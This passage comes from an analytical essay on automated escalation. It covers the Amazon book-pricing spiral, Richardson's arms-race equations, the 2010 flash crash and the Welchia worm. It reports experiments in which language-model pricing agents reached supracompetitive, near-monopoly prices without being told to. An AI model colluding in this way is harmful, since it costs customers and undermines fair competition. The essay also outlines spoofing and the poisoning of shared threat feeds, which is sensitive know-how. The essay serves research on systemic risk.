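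Decision time is the main limit on the speed of cyber conflict only when somebody has already prepared the attack or when it needs hardly any preparation, as with a flood of traffic from an existing botnet. Cyber conflict is often cited as a case where human decisions set the pace, because code arrives almost at once. If an attack takes a tenth of a second and an official takes five minutes to decide on it, removing the official makes each round about 3,000 times faster. But if the attacker first needs two months to find a way in, saving five minutes changes almost nothing.

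Automation can also give people more time. Programs that compare several independent sensors could expose a false alarm before it reached a commander, and programs that block an intrusion could limit the damage while officials work out who was responsible. Such fast defenses weaken the case for immediate retaliation because the defender is safer while it waits.

### Whether AI shortens the preparation

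Technical progress could weaken the argument from slow preparation. The five operations Maschmeyer studied date from 2014 to 2017, before today's AI systems existed. His trade-off also holds only "all else equal", so a better tool could make an operation faster without making it weaker or less controlled. Much of the work he describes is studying unfamiliar software, finding flaws and writing code, which AI can help with.

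The 2015 blackout suggests where AI could save time. After an employee opened one of Sandworm's emails, the hackers needed about five months to reach the equipment that controlled the power supply, then another 14 months to learn how to operate it. If AI had cut the learning to one day, the operation would still have taken about five months. Faster work could have shortened that stage too, but some delays depend on the victim, who has to open the email or leave the vulnerability unpatched.

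Evidence from 2026 only partly supports the concern. Wilson and Donnelly list self-adapting malware among existing capabilities. Such malware could help an attacker replace a tool that the defender had blocked, which would shorten the pauses that Borghard and Lonergan rely on. But their list does not show how much time an attacker saves between choosing a well-defended target and disrupting it. A useful test would measure that whole interval against defenders who also had AI and could change their systems during the attack.

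AI would have to make preparation very much faster for an attacker to prepare a new serious strike during an automated exchange. If AI did all the work a thousand times faster, two months of preparation would still take nearly an hour and a half. That is long enough for an operator to disconnect a system, but perhaps not for two governments to understand what was happening. A smaller speedup could still matter, because states could build up more access before a crisis and replace lost access more quickly during one.

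Defenders can also use automation, which may remove an attacker's prepared access sooner. According to Maschmeyer, all the power companies in the 2015 attack had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it. A defence that automatically removed the intruders at that point could have prevented the blackout without touching any foreign computers.

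## Does each reaction provoke a larger one? The pricing spiral on Amazon

A flash war requires each reply to be larger than the last. Two programs produced this kind of growth in April 2011 while pricing a biology textbook on Amazon, and the case is unusually well documented. The book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, was published in 1992 and was out of print. The biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory often consulted it, and when a researcher there went to buy another copy, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. Eisen watched the prices for more than a week and described them in a blog post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

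Eisen first suspected a joke, but both sellers of the new copies had many customer ratings from the previous year, more than 8,000 for profnath and more than 125,000 for bordeebook. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by the end of that day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eisen noticed that this was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as the day before. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The pattern held for the next week.

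Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. He thought profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a tiny amount. Bordeebook's rule was harder to explain, since a more expensive copy should attract no buyers. A few customers might pay more for a seller with a long record of good ratings, but Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book. It would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it always added a margin to profnath's price.

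The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. Correcting a price does not by itself correct the rule that produced it, and Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April. Three days later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, profnath had dropped out, and a third seller was offering a better copy for $197.67. These later prices do not fit the old multipliers exactly, so someone may have changed a rule or another seller may have become involved.

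### The gain of the loop

Each full round multiplied the price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.2684, which is the loop's gain. At that rate, the price doubles in about 2.9 rounds.

Two fixed multipliers explain nearly everything Eisen saw. When he first looked, bordeebook's price was about $2,198,177, which is 1.270589 times profnath's $1,730,045.91. Two rounds of growth raise bordeebook's price to about $3,536,674, less than two dollars from the price he recorded at the end of the next day. Eight more rounds raise it to about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak. These prices do not require a malfunction in either program.

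Nobody recorded where the spiral began. If it started from $134.97, the price to which bordeebook later returned, it needed about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day. The price would have passed $1,000 on the ninth day, six weeks before the peak. The loop was slow enough for the owners to stop, but apparently nobody was watching. The 2015 warning about flash wars used this case as an example, but that warning was about speed, which was not the problem here.

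Profnath's program always undercut its rival, but this hardly slowed the rise. Because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17 per cent would have produced a gain above 1. If Eisen guessed correctly, bordeebook needed a much larger markup than that to cover the cost of buying the book.

If profnath had undercut by 25 per cent instead, the gain would have been 0.75 × 1.270589, or about 0.953. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would have fallen to about $83 after ten rounds and kept falling towards zero. Two purely proportional rules have no sensible price at which to stop, so they need a fixed quantity, such as a minimum price or the cost of the book.

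A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the rise. If profnath's price had been capped at $200, bordeebook's price, starting again from $134.97, would have gone to $171.20, then $217.15, then $254.12, and stayed there, because profnath's price could no longer rise. If bordeebook's price had been capped at $200 instead, the prices would have settled at $200 for bordeebook and $199.66 for profnath. Such limits are ordinary features of commercial pricing software, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, but Eisen concluded that neither bookseller's program had such a check built in.

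### Richardson's arms-race equations

The booksellers' rules contained nothing but multiplication. A more general description of two sides reacting to each other comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that made him known in the study of conflict:

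dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two nations' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The "defence coefficients" k and l measure how strongly each nation responds to the other's arms. The constants α and β represent the fatigue and expense of keeping up a nation's own arms, which hold back growth. The terms g and h represent grievances, which are positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one.

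The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the two levels settle at an equilibrium if αβ is greater than kl, but move away from it if kl is greater, in which case an arms race can grow exponentially. Dividing by αβ turns the condition for instability into (k/α) × (l/β) > 1. The ratio k/α is the amount by which one nation would eventually raise its arms for each extra unit its rival held, so the product is the gain of the loop, like the product of the booksellers' multipliers.

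The condition does not include the grievances g and h, so two nations with no grievances can still enter an arms race if each responds strongly enough to the other's weapons. Richardson suspected that people often mistook such defensiveness for aggression. Two cyber programs whose only purpose is defence could also satisfy the condition.

Let x and y be the number of attacks a minute that two automated defences make on each other. Let α and β both be 1 per minute, so that each defence's activity dies away quickly if nothing renews it. Let g and h both be 10, to represent the activity that false alarms and unrelated intrusions keep adding. Both defences start at zero. The two cases differ only in how strongly the defences respond to each other.

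| Minutes | Attacks a minute by each side, k = l = 0.8 | Attacks a minute by each side, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 43 | 319 |
| 20 | 49 | 2,680 |
| 30 | 50 | 20,121 |

With coefficients of 0.8, the gain is 0.64 and each side levels off at 50 attacks a minute. With coefficients of 1.2, the gain is 1.44 and the attacks grow without limit. Even a stable exchange can settle at a high level, since with coefficients of 0.99 each side would level off at 1,000 attacks a minute.

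The two defences can have different coefficients. If one had a coefficient of 1.5 and the other 0.5, the gain would be 0.75, and they would settle at 100 and 60 attacks a minute. As with the price ceiling, one side can keep an aggressive rival from driving the exchange out of control if its own response is moderate enough.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair among them is stable. With coefficients of 0.6, for example, any two of these defences would settle down. But if three defences all responded to one another, each would make 1.2 attacks a minute in response to one attack a minute from each of its two rivals, and the total would grow.

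Richardson also tried a version in which each nation responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. He rejected it because it is always stable, and real arms races do occur. Engineers, however, can choose the rule that an automated defence follows. If the two defences with coefficients of 1.2 responded to the gap instead of the rival's total, they would settle at only 10 attacks a minute. A defence that tries to match its attacker is therefore much safer than one that keeps adding force for as long as the attacker is active.

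### How far the equations can be trusted

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a total of £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. By his estimate, the excess over about £195 million roughly doubled every year. The fit was remarkably close, but it was based on only four data points. Smith points out that exponential growth can also come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry, or from a response to some third country. He concludes that later statistical work has found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases until the pattern apparently broke down after 1997.

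The same doubt applies to any growing exchange in cyberspace. Eisen had stronger evidence for a loop than rising totals, because he could predict each seller's price from the one its rival had just set.

Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) called treating large groups in this way a caricature, and discussed a version with terms for submissiveness, since a nation may give way to a stronger rival. The caricature is less of a problem for programs, which follow fixed rules unless somebody changes them. But the basic model leaves out several things that matter in cyber conflict.

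The equations assume that each side detects everything the other does. If each defence in the unstable example detected only 80 per cent of the attacks on it, its effective coefficient would fall from 1.2 to 0.96, and the exchange would settle at 250 attacks a minute instead of growing. Poor detection can thus prevent a runaway interaction. False alarms add to g and h if they occur at a steady rate, but they raise the effective coefficients if they increase with the rival's activity.

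The basic equations also leave out delay. If each defence detected the other's activity five minutes late, the attacks in the unstable example would eventually double about every 23 minutes rather than every three and a half. The delay would give people more time to intervene, but the growth would not stop by itself.

The model also has no limit on targets or on ways into them. Real attacks would run out of both, as in the earlier example of two states using up their prepared footholds. The model leaves out deliberate restraint too, because k and l stay constant however serious the consequences become. After a hospital loses power, a minister may decide that the response has gone far enough and order the defence to stop, but the equations can't represent that decision.

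### Do interacting pricing programs explode, cycle or settle?

Eisen thought he could not have stumbled on the only spiral of this kind. Yet absurd prices are uncommon, even though automatic pricing is common. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found pricing programs widespread on Amazon's marketplace, which implies that much of the competition there is between programs.

Strange prices still appear, but their causes are often unclear. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) reported a price of $33,634.25 for a book that another site offered for $17.76. Readers suggested either that two pricing programs had reacted to each other or that someone had pasted a product number into the price column of a spreadsheet. The cause remained unknown because nobody had recorded whether each seller's price followed the other's.

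Experiments can show what each program reacted to. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents based on the language model GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but it had no information about how demand worked and could communicate only through its prices. The researchers ran the experiment 42 times, with two sets of instructions.

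The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, where neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. When their instructions stressed long-term profit, they earned nearly as much as a monopolist could. The prices were bad for customers, but they did not spiral upwards. An agent tended to follow its rival's price changes, both up and down, but the effect faded over several periods.

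Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number and characteristics of competing agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to value future profits priced about 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival's prices. It was 36 per cent with three sellers and 3 per cent with five. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, also found that two language-model agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to, and that letting them communicate strengthened the effect.

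Other designs produced cycles. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated market for identical goods in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. They first let seven conventional learning programs compete in every possible pairing for 10 million periods. Of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum.

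The same language model priced very differently depending on how the researchers set it up. Agents that chose a price every period using a full record of past prices kept prices high when they competed with each other. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, moved close to the competitive price. Some mixed pairs went through repeated cycles in which one agent raised its price, the other sold just below it, and the higher-priced agent briefly cut its price to win customers back.

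One of these runs resembled the Amazon spiral. A simple program raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without a sale. From the third period onwards, the language-model agent matched its price exactly. The two shared the customers, so the simple program made a sale every time and raised its price again. They reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there. Because the steps were equal, the price rose steadily rather than exponentially. Bichler and colleagues report only a single run.

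In these experiments, prices mostly settled, sometimes cycled and never exploded. But the experiments cannot show how often prices would explode elsewhere. Bichler and colleagues allowed only prices between 0.10 and 0.36, so an explosion was impossible. Fish and colleagues included text to discourage their agents from pricing above a certain ceiling. The agents in both experiments also pursued profit, and a price that is too high loses sales. The booksellers' programs apparently ignored both sales and the 15 used copies on the same page.

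A cyber defence has no lost sales to restrain it, so it would need some other measure of the harm done by escalating. A program might scale back its replies if it tracked the damage they did to hospitals or allies, but it would have no basis for doing so if it measured only how much enemy activity remained. The pricing experiments are therefore reassuring only about defences whose rules take the harm from escalation into account.

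### What a defence would need for a gain above 1

Suppose each defence detects some share of the strikes against it and answers every strike it detects. Its factor in the loop is that share multiplied by the number of strikes in each answer. The loop's gain is the product of the two sides' factors.

If both defences detect 90 per cent of strikes and answer each detected strike with one of their own, the gain is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the exchange dies out. One-for-one replies therefore cannot sustain growth if either side misses any strikes. If each detected strike draws 1.4 strikes in return, the gain rises to about 1.59, but at the same reply rate it falls to 0.96 if both sides detect only 70 per cent. For the exchange to grow, the two sides' combined replies must outnumber the attacks they detect by enough to make up for the strikes both sides miss.

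Such excess could have an innocent cause, as bordeebook's markup probably did. An engineer who could not tell which of four neighbouring servers an attacker was using might have the program disable all four. Suppose the rival's defence treated each loss as a separate attack. Even if it missed 70 per cent of them and answered the rest one for one, the loop would have a gain of 1.2.

The size of the reply also has to depend on the size of the attack. A defence that disables ten servers an hour, however heavily its rival attacks, may do serious damage. But it adds to Richardson's g rather than his k, because its replies don't grow with the attacks.

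## What happens when many programs react to one signal? The flash crash of 2010

The booksellers' two programs reacted to each other's prices. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, thousands of traders and their programs reacted to prices and trading volumes that they all helped to produce. That afternoon, American share indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

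The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading. It traces the crash to one very large automated sale and other programs' reactions to it. Later research and a criminal case have complicated that explanation.

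### Futures, depth and volume

A futures contract on a share index lets an investor gain or lose money as the index moves, without owning any shares. The E-mini is such a contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the sale makes money if the shares fall. SPY, a fund that trades on the stock exchanges, follows the same index. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY or the underlying shares, which pulls the prices back together.

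Traders who are willing to wait post offers to buy or sell at a stated price, which stay open until someone accepts them or the trader cancels. A market's buy-side depth is the total value of its open offers to buy. A trader who wants to sell at once takes the highest of these offers first and then the lower ones, so a sale pushes the price down further when depth is low. Volume is the number of contracts that have changed hands. A market can have enormous volume and hardly any depth if the same contracts pass quickly among traders who don't want to keep them.

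Market makers supply much of the depth by offering both to buy and to sell at slightly different prices, hoping to earn the difference. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly, often do the same. Neither group was obliged to keep making offers in the E-mini market.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

Worries about European government debt had unsettled the markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the value of buy orders waiting to be filled in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

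At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The CFTC and SEC did not name the company, but a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, but Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished the sale in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

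High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The rise in volume made the selling program sell faster. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs who bought the cheaper E-minis sold SPY and individual shares at the same time, so SPY fell about 3 per cent too.

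Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The CFTC and SEC compared this rapid passing of contracts to a game of hot potato. The price dropped a further 1.7 per cent in these 15 seconds, and buy-side depth fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of its morning level. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the index future lost 12.75 points in about half a second when several participants together sold 1,100 contracts, less than 1.5 per cent of the size of the mutual fund's order.

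### The five-second halt

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was meant to interrupt a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The safeguard activated when these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points.

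During the halt, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but nobody could complete a trade. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price, as it did at the beginning of each trading day. Some of the selling pressure eased during the pause, and buyers returned. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and the E-mini later rose more than 40 points.

The timing suggests that the halt helped, but low prices might have attracted buyers within a few more seconds anyway. The halt covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares had their worst trades after 2:45, when some sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and most did not return to normal prices until about 3:00. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

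### The loop through volume

The selling program based how much it sold on recent trading volume. But that volume included its own sales and every resale of those contracts, so the faster other traders resold them, the more the program sold.

Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, whatever the program does. In the first minute the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 900 contracts. If each of these changes hands five times within the minute, counting the original sale, they add 4,500 to the volume, for a total of 14,500. In the next minute the program sells 9 per cent of 14,500, or 1,305. The table compares this with markets where each contract changes hands once or 15 times.

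| | Changes hands once | Five times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Sold in minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| Sold in minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| Sold in minute 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| Sold in minute 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 8,959 |
| Minutes to sell 75,000 | 76 | 47 | 8 |

The loop's gain is 0.09 times the number of times each contract changes hands, so sales grow without levelling off only if that number is above about 11. If it is 15, for example, sales grow until the program has no contracts left to sell. If each contract changes hands five times, sales level off at about 1,636 a minute, roughly two-thirds faster than if nobody resold anything. A loop with a gain well below 1 can therefore still do harm, because it enlarges the original disturbance.

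In the last 15 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept. But some of those contracts came from other sellers. The burst was also much shorter than the minute over which the program measured volume, so much of its effect on the program's selling would have come after the halt. These figures are not enough to establish that the gain stayed above 1 from 2:32 onwards.

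Neither the example nor the program's rule includes price. A rule that stopped selling after the price fell 2 per cent would have kept rising volume from triggering further sales. Other traders' programs did react to price, and their reactions could form separate loops, such as the cascade of stop orders.

### What high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, using data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They used only behaviour from before the crash to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day but held small positions. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second.

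The high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, while market makers tended to do the reverse. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' did not. As on the earlier days, the high-frequency traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000. In the 13 minutes before the halt, investors reducing their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors buying to keep bought. Fast traders could trade these extra contracts among themselves but could not hold that many.

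Trading programs can contribute to a crash even when their behaviour doesn't change. Selling 2,000 contracts has little effect on prices in a deep market, but by 2:44 the market was no longer deep, and the sales coincided with further price falls. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". These traders had demanded immediate trades ahead of slower participants, which made trading more costly for everyone else.

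The evidence about cause is limited. Kirilenko and colleagues compared traders' holdings with prices but made no causal claim from the comparison, because prices affect what traders hold and their purchases affect prices. The records covered only completed trades, so the researchers could not see offers that traders cancelled or stopped making. The CFTC and SEC based part of their own account on an early version of this research, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

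### Whether one seller was to blame

The case against the mutual fund rests on the size of its order and the settings of its selling program. No trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year, and the settings let the program keep selling as the price collapsed.

However, by 2:45 the program had sold only about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts that longer-term sellers had sold on net. It sold its last 40,000 contracts after the halt, in about six minutes ending around 2:51. That was roughly 6,700 a minute, compared with 2,700 a minute before the halt, yet prices rose rapidly. If heavy selling by this program had been enough to cause a crash, the price should have fallen fastest after the halt. The supply of buyers evidently mattered at least as much as the speed of the sale.

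Kirilenko and colleagues report a different objection from the market-data company Nanex, which argued that the program only posted offers to sell and waited, never accepting other traders' offers to buy. If so, it could not have used up the market's depth directly, though a large stock of waiting sell offers might still have discouraged buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's own orders and found that half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Because this finding comes from the orders themselves, it is strong evidence against Nanex's version.

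Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, nonetheless shift attention away from the seller and suggest that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in Chicago with buyers in the stock market by buying futures and selling shares. If they stop, the seller can rely only on buyers on its own exchange, and the sale becomes extremely costly. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their explanation fits the view of the CFTC and SEC that arbitrageurs were either unable or unwilling to buy enough in the final seconds. In the preceding minutes, arbitrage had spread the fall to the stock market. The link between the markets may therefore have done harm at 2:42, before its failure made the crash worse at 2:45.

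### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, of manipulating the E-mini that day. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleged that from June 2009 he planned and used an automated system for spoofing, which means posting large orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Large false offers to sell make it look as if the price is about to fall, and other traders' programs may lower their own prices in response. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's spoofing contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

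In November 2016, the CFTC announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). In settling the civil case, he also admitted the complaint's allegations. The court order found that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). He also received a permanent trading ban, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m*.

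Sarao's admission shows that an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* in October 2010 was wrong to say there had been no market manipulation. But it does not establish how much of the fall Sarao caused, and his manipulation on at least 11 other days did not produce a comparable crash. Spoofing may have weakened an already fragile market, just as one small failure at Three Mile Island mattered only in combination with others. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen this effect in the records they used either, because a successful spoof order never becomes a trade.

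The E-mini crash therefore has no agreed single cause. There is good evidence that the selling program, the limited capacity of fast traders and the thin market depth all contributed. It is harder to estimate how much Sarao's orders contributed.

### Programs that did harm by switching themselves off

The loop through volume did harm because programs kept trading, but much of the harm in individual shares after 2:45 came from programs that had stopped. Many firms had set their automated systems to pause trading after a sharp price move until a person had checked what was happening. The fall in the index triggered many of these pauses at about the same time.

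The people who then took over reasonably worried about whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data, and whether their systems could handle the number of orders. Prices were falling in so many kinds of security that some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms reduced their offers, and a significant number left the market. Others returned to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could cover only some of the shares they normally traded.

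Meanwhile sell orders kept arriving, many of them from small investors whose stop orders had been triggered by the falling prices. Firms that usually bought such investors' shares themselves began to pass the orders on to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining buyers. Market makers had a duty to quote prices, and some met it with stub quotes, which are offers to trade at absurd prices that they don't expect anyone to accept. Some sell orders could be matched only with these quotes, so a share in a large company could sell for a penny.

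Each firm's pause limited its own losses, but together the pauses removed the buyers everyone had counted on. Suppose ten firms share the buying equally, and a certain sale lowers the price by 1 per cent when all ten are present. The same sale lowers it by about 1.1 per cent with nine firms, 2 per cent with five and 10 per cent with one. If one firm's program switches off after a fall of 1 per cent and the next firm's after 1.1 per cent, each departure can set off another, even though none of these programs sells anything.

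The exchange's halt in the E-mini stopped sellers as well as buyers, whereas these pauses by individual firms left sellers in the market. The two kinds of safeguard can have opposite effects on the market, even though they can look identical to the engineer who writes the threshold.

It is hard to say how much withdrawal contributed to the earlier fall in the E-mini, because depth disappears both when sellers use up the waiting buy orders and when buyers cancel them. The evidence is better for individual shares because the CFTC and SEC interviewed many of the firms that had paused trading.

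### What the cyber counterparts would be

In cyber defence, the closest equivalent to a market price is information that many networks act on automatically, such as a shared list of hostile addresses. Suppose the list wrongly includes a service that thousands of organisations use to check passwords. Each organisation that blocks the service is protecting itself from an apparent attack, but if hospitals, banks and their suppliers all block it within a minute, their staff lose access to systems that nobody has attacked.

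This would resemble the withdrawal from individual shares, and it needs no feedback loop. A loop would arise if the blocking produced further alerts. For example, programs that lose a connection often try again, and a surge of repeated attempts can look like hostile traffic. If a false alert made 100 networks disconnect, and each disconnection led on average to 0.8 more, the process would end after about 500 disconnections in total. If each led on average to 1.2 more, the process would continue until no networks were left to disconnect or somebody stopped it.

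A cyber defence could also rely on a faulty measure, as the selling program did in judging liquidity. It might scan other machines more intensively as the number of alerts in a shared feed rises. If other organisations' defences report that scanning as suspicious, the alert count will partly reflect the program's own activity. Counting separate attackers instead of alerts would weaken this feedback loop, if the program could tell one attacker from another.

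Sarao's method may be the most troubling part of the flash crash to carry over to cyber conflict. An attacker who planted false evidence in a shared feed could cause defenders' own programs to do the damage by disconnecting the defenders' systems. Borghard and Lonergan argue that serious attacks need access prepared in advance, but that requirement would be less of an obstacle here because the attacker would need access only to the feed.

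Rival states, however, are unlikely to trust the same alerts, so the comparison is closer for organisations within one country or alliance than for the exchange between Country A and Country B. A rival government might still take a sudden mass disconnection for preparation for an attack. People would then be reacting to what the programs had done, which is slower than what happened on 6 May.

Halting a network would also do more harm than halting a futures market. Almost nobody suffers if a futures market closes for five seconds, since a trade can usually wait. Many network services have to respond immediately, so stopping the traffic stops the service. A cyber defence that paused all traffic to prevent a cascade could cause much of the disruption it was meant to prevent.

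### Which losses the exchanges reversed

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, which supervises American brokers, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 prices.

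The cut-off left some investors with large losses. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but let a sale at $17 stand. Once the price recovered, an investor who had sold at $17 was $23 a share worse off than one who had held on. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that many more trades at badly depressed prices remained valid.

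The possibility that trades would be cancelled also did some harm during the crash, because it gave firms another reason to stop trading. A firm that bought a share in one place and sold it in another could end up with an unwanted position if the exchanges later cancelled only one of the trades. Firms listed this risk among their concerns when they decided whether to keep trading. The SEC later worked with the exchanges and FINRA on clearer rules for cancelling trades.

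The exchanges could reverse trades because each trade was an entry in a shared record that identified the price and both parties, who had accepted rules that allowed cancellation. Some effects of a cyber defence are equally easy to undo. An operator can remove a mistaken block, and a company with good backups can restore erased files. But restoring a hospital's network cannot undo the delay to a patient's treatment, and no later decision can undo the theft of data.

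## Can a defensive program do the damage itself? Welchia against Blaster

In August 2003 the counter-worm Welchia removed Blaster from Windows computers and installed the update that prevented reinfection. It still disrupted many networks more than Blaster had, including a US Navy network that had kept Blaster out.

### A flaw, a patch and two worms

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw in the part of Windows that handles requests from other computers to carry out a task. *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004) explains that this component did not check how much data it was receiving. An attacker could send more than it had room for, overwrite other parts of the computer's memory with the excess, and then run any code on the machine. Microsoft released a patch with the announcement.

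Blaster began to spread through the flaw 26 days later. It slowed the internet and made computers restart, but its programmed attack on a Microsoft website failed, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*.

Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared a week after Blaster, on 18 August. It spread through the same flaw and through a second one in Microsoft's web server software. On each new computer, it checked whether a copy of itself was already there. It then installed itself, removed Blaster if it was present, and checked the date. If the year was 2004, it deleted itself. Otherwise it downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster used, but left the web server flaw open. It then restarted the computer so the patch would take effect and searched for more computers to infect.

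It is unclear whether Welchia's author meant well, though the worm's effect on networks was the same either way. Weaver and Ellis (2006) write in *White worms don't work* that Welchia opened a back door on infected machines and installed the patch only to keep rivals out. However, Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) describes the open connection as the channel through which new victims received the worm. Welchia was also set to delete itself in 2004, which fits poorly with a plan to keep control of the machines.

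### The cost of searching

Before trying to infect a computer, Welchia sent a ping, a small message that checks whether a machine is active at an address. In an exchange between network engineers on 19 August (Segal 2003, *RE: AT&T Blocking ICMP*), Daniel Ingevaldson of Internet Security Systems suggested that these pings were causing that week's congestion. Each copy of Welchia ran 300 searches at once, while Blaster ran one at a time. Weaver and Ellis likewise blame Welchia's faulty search routine, which flooded local networks with pings, and say that Blaster searched slowly.

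Each ping was 92 bytes long. If each of the 300 searches sent one ping a second, a single copy would send 27,600 bytes a second, or about 0.22 megabits, which any office network could carry. The load grows in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies in one organisation | Pings per second | Traffic (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 221 |
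| 10,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,208 |

About 200 copies searching for outside addresses would fill an organisation's internet line if it carried 45 megabits a second. The true rate per copy may have been higher or lower, but even at a tenth of the rate assumed here, an organisation with tens of thousands of computers could have had a serious problem.

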